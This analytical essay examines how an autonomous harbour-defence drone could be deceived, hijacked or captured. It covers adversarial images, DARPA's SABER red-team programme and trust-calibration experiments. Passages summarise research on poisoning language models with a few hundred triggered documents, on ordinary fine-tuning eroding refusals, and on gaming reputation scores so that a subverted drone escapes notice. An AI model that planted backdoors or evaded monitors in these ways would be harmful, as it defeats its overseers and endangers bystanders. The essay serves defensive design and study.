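|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
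| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defence prevented a large share of the errors under attack, but it added errors on normal images and made training several times slower. Whether it is worth having depends on how often attacks occur. If *p* is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the two networks make equally many errors when:

95.2(1 − p) + 3.5p = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

This gives p ≈ 0.16. The port's cameras record thousands of innocent boats for each hostile one, so the undefended network makes fewer errors overall. But the total number of errors is the wrong measure for a weapon, because an attacker can choose to alter the image where a mislabelled boat would do the most harm.

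Later work has reduced this drawback. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used much more data and computing power to reach about 74% accuracy on altered images and 94% on normal ones. The model still misclassified about one in four altered images. These figures also assume that an attacker can make only tiny changes to an image, whereas someone who covers a boat with a tarpaulin can make much larger ones.

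The laboratory results may exaggerate the danger in another way. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated these attacks with complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Outdoors, an attacker must cope with distance, weather and changing angles, and may not know which software the drone uses.

Better tests would reduce the uncertainty. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave when an adversary is present. *RedPhys* (2026) finds that most existing benchmarks either try to provoke chatbots into writing harmful text or test physical understanding on clean inputs. These don't test whether a machine misjudges a scene that somebody has tampered with.

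A human check helps more here than with a forged position. The port operator can look at the picture of a boat and see fishing nets where the software reported a weapon. She is more likely to notice the error if the screen shows her the picture before the label and she has time to look. She can't check a forged position this way, because one stretch of dark water looks like another on a screen.

### Orders from a stolen account

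Authentication cannot stop a thief who has the operator's key, because the key produces a valid code for each order no matter who sends it. Even the software that withstood the HACMS attackers would have accepted the thief's orders.

The port might notice the drone behaving oddly, but an adaptive drone often changes its behaviour for good reasons. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard asks how operators could know that a weapon out of radio contact was uncompromised.

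A second approver means that the thief needs more than one account. How much this helps depends on whether the two accounts can fall together:

chance of losing both = chance of losing the first × chance of losing the second, given the first

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the operator's account in a given year. If headquarters' account has the same 5% chance whatever happens at the port, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both accounts are on one network, an intruder who has the first might get the second 40% of the time. The chance of losing both is then 2%, eight times as high, even though the written procedure is the same.

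An honest second approver can also be mistaken. A duty officer at headquarters who receives a tidy request from a familiar account has little reason to doubt it. The approval is much more reliable if the officer can see the harbour through a separate camera and telephones the operator before agreeing. The call takes time, so a port that requires it must start the procedure while the boat is further away.

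A rule-based refusal, by contrast, restricts what anyone can order from any account. If the thief orders a strike beside the ferry, the ethical governor blocks it just as it would for the real operator. The refusal is weak where the thief can falsify the facts that the rules use. Suppose the rules permit fire at a boat that has ignored a warning, and the operator records the warning by ticking a box. The thief can tick it too. If the governor instead requires the drone's own record that the loudspeaker sounded and the boat kept coming, the thief has to tamper with the drone's sensors or log as well as steal the account.

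The thief could also use the account to override a rule. Designers can prevent this by keeping the right to override in a separate account, or by allowing no override and accepting that the governor will sometimes block a lawful shot. Allowing no override seems better for a few simple limits, such as the patrol zone, because an honest operator should rarely need to exceed them in a hurry.

### A captured machine

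An advanced US military drone disappeared over Iran in late 2011 and turned up intact in Iranian hands a week later. Iran claimed to have brought it down by spoofing, but the University of Texas at Austin treats that claim as unproven. However Iran got the aircraft, it later displayed drones of much the same shape.

Defences against capture mainly protect secrets. A tamper-resistant chip stores the drone's keys in a package that is hard to open without destroying its contents, and some chips erase the keys when they detect tampering. Without the keys, the new owner cannot read encrypted maps and software or send messages that the port's network will accept. Encryption would have made the code of the Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike harder for investigators to examine.

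The chip has to distinguish an attack from an accident. Suppose the port's fleet has 200 hard landings for every capture, and the trigger misclassifies 2% of those landings as tampering. It would then wipe the keys from four sound drones for every captured one. That is tolerable if a technician can reload the keys in a few minutes, but much more serious if the drone is in the air when its keys are wiped.

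If the thief never opens the case, the chip senses nothing, but an expiring permission still stops the drone once the last renewal runs out. However, none of these measures controls the motors, which respond to any computer connected to them. A new owner with time and skill can replace the computer, which removes the ethical governor, the boundary monitor and the verified kernel without invalidating their proofs. A group that already builds its own drones may be able to do this quickly.

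The delay still gives the port time to cancel the captured drone's keys, change the codes and warn nearby ships. This works only if each drone has its own keys. If forty drones share one radio key, capturing one exposes the orders sent to all forty.

Shared software is a harder problem than shared keys. Vignard warns that the same flaw may exist in every weapon of a class, and changing the keys will not fix it. The longer a weapon is deployed, the more time an adversary has to look for weaknesses. Vignard asks whether the owner could repair such a weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. A buyer should probably know the answer before any weapon is lost.

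### What government tests have found

There is little public evidence about attacks on military AI in the field. Vignard cites a 2014 review in which the US defence department's chief tester found significant cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons examined, but those were mostly conventional systems. DARPA's earlier GARD programme developed ways to evaluate attacks on machine vision. Its current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test whole vehicles in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that the programme is needed because the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

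The SABER program is building a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by program manager Bastian (2025), sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that earlier work focused too much on the AI model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings, which an enemy can also manipulate.

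DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the organisers will vary how much the red team knows about each system. This should help to show how much attackers gain from inside knowledge, such as they might get from a captured drone. The ground vehicle comes from a DARPA programme whose software can drive without GPS, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). False satellite signals alone should therefore not stop it, and the red team will have to mislead its cameras and laser sensors.

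The programme scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, T is 0.5, C is 0.3, and an attack cuts the average speed from 10 to 4 m/s, so P is 0.4. R is then 2.5. If the red team halves its time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises by 50% to 3.75. The goal for the last experiment is a 40% increase, so the red team could meet it without doing any more damage.

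A cheaper attack is still a threat, because more enemies can afford it. But Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards for the ground vehicle, because R rises and 1/R falls as the vehicle becomes easier to attack.

For lawful conduct, the larger problem is that SABER's main measures are speed and mission success. Mission success does not distinguish a drone that kills people by mistakenly striking a fishing boat from one that flies home without firing, since both have failed their mission. The exercises also leave out traditional hacking whose effects do not involve the AI, so an order from a stolen account would probably be outside their scope.

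DARPA had published no SABER results by early December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation, followed by a ground exercise and then a drone exercise. If the schedule began with these contracts, the drone exercise will end in late 2027 at the earliest. DARPA may keep some of the findings secret.

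### The five views compared

Nobody has published a test of all five views on one machine, so the ratings below are based partly on argument. Each rating applies to one view by itself, with the port drone as the example. "Holds" means the attacker cannot break the limit with that kind of access alone. "Delays" means he needs more time, more skill or another person's mistake, and "fails" means the limit no longer restrains him.

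| View | Deceived sensors | Stolen operator account | Captured drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust model | **Fails:** the checklist, the display and the trust estimate can all use the same false data | **Delays:** the thief must also deceive headquarters | **Fails:** the new owner needs nobody's permission or trust |
| Machine ethics | **Fails:** the governor applies sound rules to false facts | **Delays:** the governor refuses forbidden acts until the thief overrides a rule or enters false facts | **Fails:** the owner can delete the rules or replace the computer |
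| Security engineering | **Delays:** the attacker must deceive several independent sensors, though a monitor with only one fails at once | **Holds:** the account cannot move the boundary or supply headquarters' firing key, provided there is no override | **Delays:** secure start-up protects the original computer until the owner replaces it |
| Restricted access | **Fails:** the attacker never has to log in | **Fails:** the thief has what the lock requires, until the port cancels the account | **Delays:** expired permissions and erased keys stop the drone until the owner replaces its computer |
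| Human responsibility | **Fails:** a deceived commander may act lawfully and still kill civilians | **Delays:** a person at headquarters can refuse, if that person has separate evidence | **Fails:** the law binds the new owner but cannot stop the drone |

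## Can a system keep learning without changing its own limits?

A boundary monitor protects against someone using a stolen account only while the boundary stays where the engineers put it. The five views differ on how much of an adaptive drone should change as it works. IMPACTS makes adaptivity a condition of trust, because an operator has less reason to rely on a machine that never learns what she wants. Security engineers want the limits to stay fixed even as the rest of the machine learns. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 would also keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

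### Four things that can change

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because "adaptation" covers changes to four different things.

| What changes | Example at the port | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The screen drops minor alerts when the operator is busy | Nobody, unless it drops something she needs for a decision to fire |
| Plan | A drone flies round a storm | Nobody, if the new route stays inside the patrol zone |
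| Learned model | The software revises its picture of normal harbour traffic | Security engineers, if a limit depends on that picture |
| Limits | The patrol zone grows, or a permission step disappears | Security engineers and the UN draft |

Hou and colleagues do not ask for machines that rewrite the law, and the UN texts do not forbid all changes of plan. In the UN transcript, Türkiye said it thought the final clause still let a weapon do some things by itself, such as navigating and protecting itself.

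The Authority Pathway in Hou's design can affect the system's limits, because it switches checklists automatically and the new checklist may have looser rules. The December draft would probably require a crew member to confirm the switch.

The learned model is the hardest case. If a rule allows fire only at boats that the software classes as hostile, retraining can change which boats the system may fire at without changing the rule's wording. The patrol zone doesn't have this weakness because it is a list of coordinates.

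### How field data can shift a model

The armed group's plan to send innocent boats along one route every night shows how this can happen without anyone touching the software. In a simple version, the drones estimate how many boats use each lane and update the estimate every night:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × boats seen tonight

The drones challenge any boat in a lane where the estimate is below 0.5. If the estimate for an empty lane starts at zero and one boat uses the lane every night, the estimate after *n* nights is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes 0.5 on the fourteenth night. The drones then stop challenging boats in that lane, although the instruction to challenge unusual traffic has not changed.

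The designers could make the drones learn more slowly. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the same trick takes 69 nights. But a new ferry with one crossing a night would then also set off false alarms for 69 nights. The data from the ferry and from the armed group's boats look the same, so no learning rate can make the drones accept the ferry but still flag the boats.

### How little corrupted data is enough

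In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a large share of a language model's training data to do much harm. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

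The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The corrupted examples made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and their number mattered far more than the number of clean examples, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

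If this holds more widely, "99.9% clean data" is the wrong kind of standard, because it permits 100 bad examples in a set of 100,000 and 10,000 in a set of ten million. But the experiments used language models trained before release, so the result may not apply to drones that learn from cameras in a harbour. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the implanted behaviours, and the experiments did not test whether any of them would survive realistic safety training.

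### How ordinary training weakens safeguards

A model can also lose its safeguards without an attacker. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) further trained eight chat models that normally refuse harmful requests on harmless material. Some of it was general instructions and answers, and some was narrow tasks such as maths problems or medical exam questions. They tested the resulting 138 versions on 288 harmful requests.

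The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions. Llama 3.1 8B originally fulfilled 0.7% of harmful requests. It fulfilled 34% to 59% after light training on 1,600 examples of general instructions, and up to 84% after fuller training. Training on narrow tasks mostly did no damage, although maths problems raised the share for one other model by 23 to 35 percentage points.

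The evidence on narrow tasks is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Llama model became substantially less safe after training on a set of maths problems, while Cao and colleagues found that the same model still refused harmful requests after training on the same problems. Differences in the training method may explain the conflicting results. *RefusalGuard* also offers a partial remedy, a training method that preserved refusals much better while the models still learned the maths.

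Versions that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary starting number for the training run, varied by up to 26 points in how many harmful requests they fulfilled, so anyone approving an update cannot rely on a test of another version. A simple probe of the models' internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that fulfilled most of the harmful ones. A tester who checked only whether a model could recognise a harmful request would therefore have approved them all.

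These results come from chat models rather than port drones, but they are relevant because some designers want to use language models as ethical governors. They are a strong reason to keep at least the simple limits outside any model that will be trained further.

### Learning ashore and releasing in versions

The most direct remedy is to stop the drones from learning in flight. They record what they see, engineers retrain a copy of the model ashore, and the drones accept it only as a signed update. This gives people time to inspect the data and the retrained model before the drones use it. The delay does not clean the data, so if the engineers train on the harbour recordings without looking at them, the armed group's boats still get in.

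It helps if engineers keep provenance records showing which drone recorded each example, when and where it did so, and who labelled the example. They can then ask why a lane that was empty in March supplied 30 crossings in April, and retrain without those crossings if nobody can explain them. Given the results on corrupted data, a cap on each source's contribution should be a number of examples, not a percentage.

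A regression test checks that a new version can still do what the old one did. The port could keep 500 recorded or simulated scenes with ferries, rescue boats, surrendering crews and targets just outside the patrol zone, and reject any version that proposes to fire in one of them. It shouldn't rely on an average score instead, because the average can rise even if a version gets worse at recognising lifeboats, as long as it gets better at recognising speedboats. The testers should keep some scenes secret from the developers, who may otherwise tune the model to the test. But no fixed set of scenes will reveal a trigger that only the attacker knows.

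If a bad version gets through, the port must be able to restore an earlier one, which conflicts with the rule that drones should reject old versions of their software. The engineers can resolve this by signing the old model again under a new version number. They also have to know how far back to go. If the corruption began in April and someone notices it in July, the June version is corrupted too, so the engineers need the provenance records to identify the last clean one.

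### Approving changes in advance

Testing every update from scratch is slow, so a regulator can approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

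Under the FDA's guidance, such a plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. The maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than before. The manufacturer can make changes that follow the plan without a new application, but needs one for changes outside it, such as using the program to diagnose a different disease.

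A plan for the port could allow monthly retraining on harbour footage if each version passed the 500-scene test and a named officer signed it. The patrol zone, the warning and headquarters' permission would stay outside the plan, so no retraining could alter them. The medical analogy is imperfect because hospitals rarely have to worry about people staging cases to mislead the software. A military plan would therefore need checks for hostile data that a medical one can usually do without.

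### What 300 clean runs prove

Each new version also raises the question of how much its predecessor's record is worth. Suppose one version of the port software completes 300 test runs without breaking a limit. If its true rate of violations per run is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300. Setting this at 5% gives:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 clean runs.

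The result applies only to the version tested, and a fairly bad version can still pass. One that breaks a limit once in 200 runs on average has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If forty drones running that version each flew five missions a day for a week, they would make 1,400 flights, with about seven violations.

The estimate from the 300 test runs also depends on the test conditions resembling those in service, and on nobody trying to cause the failure. Suppose a drone misidentifies a boat only in a combination of light, angle and cargo that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary runs. There is a 3% chance that the 300 test runs include that combination. An armed group that has found it can recreate it at will, so the average failure rate in ordinary runs no longer describes the danger.

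Adding up the records of successive versions solves the problem only if the versions are equally safe, which is what the testers wanted to find out. Robertson, Cerys and colleagues (2017), in *Qualitative Reasoning about Cyber Intrusions*, faced an extreme form of this problem in a DARPA-funded project on computer networks that rearrange themselves under attack. Each arrangement was probably unique and lasted only briefly, so it never built up a record. They added that trust in a component under attack depends more on the attacker than on the component.

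When a system changes itself while running, there may be no time to test it. A project at the University of Tulsa addresses this with assurance cases, structured arguments that link each security requirement to the evidence for it. Whenever the system adapts, software updates the case and shows which arguments no longer have support. This is useful for finding gaps in the evidence, but it cannot fill them. By contrast, the proofs about the kernel and the boundary monitor remain valid from one version to the next.

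### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. It does not specify when a modified weapon counts as a new one. To address this, the December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) calls for states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

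By that test, enlarging the patrol zone needs a review, but making the screen layout at the port clearer does not. Retraining the boat classifier changes how the drone identifies targets, so it seems to need a review too, unless the change is too small to count as significant.

The experts never settled how small that is. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that observers at a January consultation questioned the word "significantly" in the clause on mission parameters. They also noted that AI systems receive updates continuously, and wanted operators to get new training when a weapon changes. In September, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and other countries about "substantial" (transcript in United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). The next day the chair presented a draft that used "material" instead, because he found terms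 like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

"Material" is not obviously clearer. Engineers could define it by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 harbour scenes and sending the update to a lawyer if any protected boat became a target. They should compare each version with the last one a lawyer reviewed rather than with last month's, because ten updates that each increase the number of boats classed as hostile by 2% increase it by about 22% together, even if no single update seems material.

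States may also apply different standards. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the experts that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a requirement that target identification be adequately predictable and reliable throughout a weapon's life. The experts deleted those words, which would have given reviewers of a retrained model something to measure. Directive 3000.09 is more practical because it requires regression tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work.

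### The cost of standing still

Reviews take time, during which the armed group will adapt. Suppose a new model recognises 95% of hostile boats, and the group's changes of paint, cargo and route reduce this by two points a week. If the port updates the model every two weeks, the average is 93%. If legal review and testing lengthen the cycle to 13 weeks, the average falls to 82%, and by the end of each cycle the drones miss almost a third of hostile boats. An outdated model may also endanger civilians if fishermen buy new kinds of boats that it was not trained on.

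Preventing all adaptation would also remove a defence. Robertson and colleagues simulated a network that moved its work away from computers that were no longer trusted. With 26% more computing resources than the minimum, it could avoid most attacks. The simulation assumed perfect detection of attacks and instant switching, so real networks would do worse. This kind of adaptation changes only the plan, so it is compatible with fixed limits.

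It therefore makes sense to let different parts of the system change at different speeds. The interface and the plan can adapt during a flight, the model can change every week or two under a pre-approved change plan, and the limits can change only when a person with the authority to change them does so. The drawback for the port is that a drone may encounter a new disguise several days before it receives an update.

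Designers could shorten that delay by letting the drones learn in flight, but only to become more restrained. A drone might learn by itself to leave more boats alone, while learning to treat more boats as hostile would require a signed release. This would protect bystanders from a corrupted model but not the fuel berth, because the armed group teaches the drones to leave boats alone by sending its own every night. The port would need a separate alarm that does not learn, such as a fixed radar, to watch the lane.

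## Does a measured level of trust lead to the right decisions?

If only a person may change a limit or approve a strike, the outcome depends on how well she judges what the machine shows her. The trust-model view is that measuring her trust, and correcting it when it doesn't match the machine's trustworthiness, would protect that judgement. This helps only if people with the right level of trust make the right decisions, and experiments give limited support for this.

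### Following a robot that has already failed

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. In their Georgia Tech study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it entered the wrong room and circled twice on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door that everyone had come in through.

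All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. People questioned the robot only if it made an obvious mistake during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may have guessed that the fire was not real, and a robot labelled for emergencies might plausibly know a better exit. But the result is a problem for a trust manager that estimates an operator's trust before the mission. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A port operator could therefore express healthy doubt about a drone in a questionnaire completed under calm conditions, and still follow its advice in an emergency.

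### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

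People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. Telling people that the AI had been tested extensively, rather than that it was still being tested, raised the chance by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who already trusted AI in general took more notice of this information than sceptics did.

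In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures for wrong advice come from the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from a guide.

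| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

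The two groups trusted AI almost equally, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, a difference that trust scores would not have shown. In the statistical model, a person's trust in AI also did not predict whether they would follow it.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, since they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. But other differences between the cadets and the public could also explain it, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the cadets took the survey three years later.

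Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of rounds it is based on matches the total with AI advice. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. Too little trust can still lead to deaths. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

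### Random advice about whether to kill

People relied on advice much more heavily in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then had to remember which symbol had marked one of the images. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer, and they chose whether to fire a missile.

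In the first experiment, 135 people reversed 58% of the identifications the robot disagreed with. In the second, 423 people reversed 67%. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their minds more often, so a favourable opinion of the machine did predict reliance here, but relying on it made their decisions less accurate.

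Neither task closely resembles real targeting, and their results may differ for several reasons. One possibility is that people in the easier aircraft rounds could work out the answer, while people in the missile task had only the memory of a brief flash. If that explains the difference, giving the port operator evidence she can check may help more than adjusting how much she trusts the drone.

### How researchers measure trust

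Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods into three families:

- **Questionnaires** ask people how much they trust a system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a scale of only three questions that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Intentions are not actions, however, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* recommends pairing questionnaires with records of what people do.
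- **Reliance behaviour** includes how often people accept advice, how long they take and what they delegate. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that the same choice can hide different attitudes. One operator may accept a classification because she believes it, and another because she has no time to check.
- **Body signals** include heart rate, eye movements, brain activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, lower skin conductance tends to go with greater trust. A sensor can record it without interrupting the operator, but *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) warns that such signals are hard to interpret. A bored operator might look much like a trusting one.

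These measures often disagree. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that compared people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found a "quite low" average correlation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* says the relationship is generally positive but varies widely, because workload and risk also affect what people do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong link and others that found large gaps. Hou's trust manager would therefore give different warnings depending on which measure it used.

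### Why the right average is not enough

Even a perfect measure of overall trust would not guarantee the right decisions. Suppose the port software labels 100 boats as hostile or innocent and gets 80 right. Two operators each accept 80 of the labels and reverse the other 20, so both rely on the software exactly as often as it is right.

| Operator | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
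|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |
| Indiscriminate | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |

A comparator would detect no gap between a trust of 0.8 and a trustworthiness of 0.8 for either operator. But the indiscriminate operator accepts four in five labels whether they are right or wrong, and does worse than if she had accepted them all.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. It concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal this ability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting results and concludes that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee better performance. It adds that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, so the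 average level of trust may not describe either group.

Some remedies work without a trust score. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately when they had to think for themselves or were given a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, so a trust manager that responds to over-trust by displaying how poor the camera image is may not help. Most of the experiments used novices, so the port should test these remedies on its own operators, for example by having an operator record her own judgment about a boat before the screen shows the software's label.

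### When a subverted drone looks normal

Questionnaires, reliance behaviour and body signals all describe the operator. If an intruder has corrupted a drone but its display looks normal, the operator's answers, choices and skin conductance will probably stay normal too.

A long record of reliable performance makes the intruder's task easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose in *Human Autonomy Teaming* that trust also has inertia, so a bad experience changes it less when it has long been steady. Their model is not an experimental result. If it is right, the armed group would do better to let a corrupted drone work well for months and change only how it classifies one type of boat.

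### Trust scores between machines

Machines can also score one another, for instance so that one drone can ignore reports from another with a bad record. Cools and Maathuis's review includes a proposal for a reputation system that checks whether messages between drones describe real events. A simple way to keep such a record is the beta score:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A drone with no record scores 1/2. The added 1 and 2 prevent a single act from pushing the score to 0 or 1, so one good act raises it only to 2/3. The score is the probability that the next act will be good, if every act has the same unknown chance of being good and all values of that chance were equally likely at the start.

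A drone with 18 good acts and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or 0.86. Suppose the port stops relying on any drone that scores below 0.7, and the armed group takes over this one. After five more bad acts it scores 19/27, just above 0.70, and the sixth lowers it to 19/28, or 0.68. The group can therefore commit six bad acts before the port reacts. If the drone's record were ten times as long, with 180 good acts and 20 bad ones, the group could commit 57.

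The calculation goes wrong because the formula assumes that the chance of a good act is fixed, but subversion changes it. Three remedies help, though each has a drawback.

**Faster forgetting** gives recent acts more weight. If the port multiplies the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new act, the drone with 18 good acts and 2 bad ones falls below 0.7 after four more bad acts instead of six. But four false alarms in fog would also ground a drone that was behaving properly. And after 22 further acts, an attack on a fishing boat would carry less than a tenth of its original weight.

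**Weighting by severity** counts a serious act as several ordinary ones. If firing outside the patrol zone counts as ten bad acts, one such shot lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.59. Somebody has to set the weights, and the score still falls only after the shot. The armed group could also ground a properly working drone with one forged report of a serious violation.

**Independent evidence** comes from sources that the drone and its attacker do not control, such as harbour radar. Without it, subverted drones can raise one another's scores with false reports. Twelve false reports of good conduct would raise the score of a drone with 4 good acts and 6 bad ones from 0.42 to 0.71. Requiring independent evidence prevents this, but the port has to pay for extra sensors, and drones that work where nobody can observe them build up a record slowly.

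Designers can look for such weaknesses before an attacker does. *Strategic and Adaptive Behaviours in Trust Systems*, a 2021 doctoral thesis by Gunes, treats the search as an optimisation problem. A program generates attacks that inject false evidence into a trust system and samples the possible attacks efficiently, which allows a fair comparison of how well different systems resist them. The port could run such a search on its own scoring rule, but an armed group that knew the rule could do the same.

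### Reliability and moral character

Even with better evidence, the port would still have to define a good act. If it counts punctual patrols and accurate reports, 18 good acts are no evidence of whether the drone would hold its fire near a ferry.

Wood bases this objection on a distinction drawn by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use about trust. Performance trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood argues that it is therefore a mistake to measure trustworthiness on a single scale. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that soldiers in a conventional war would trust.

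*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a questionnaire that scores moral trust in a chatbot separately from performance trust. Separate scores are better than one blended number, but they still measure what people believe about the chatbot, not how it behaves.

Hou could fairly reply that IMPACTS already requires integrity as well as capability, so a reliable drone that ignored civilians would fail it. That answers the objection to the theory, but the trust manager still has to turn integrity into a number. If it then averages integrity with capability, a high capability score can hide a low integrity score. A drone that scores 0.95 for capability and 0.45 for integrity averages 0.70, the same as a drone that scores 0.70 for both. Setting a separate minimum for each score would prevent this. The integrity score would also need to be based on tests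 of conduct, such as whether the drone holds fire when civilians are near, and those tests would then provide most of the assurance that the drone behaves ethically.

### Humans as handlers

Wood instead proposes treating people who work with opaque AI as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler cannot see inside a dog's mind but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Under this model, the port's operators would help train the drones, try to trick them, and help investigate failures after missions. They would decide when it was lawful to let a drone act and would be responsible for what it did.

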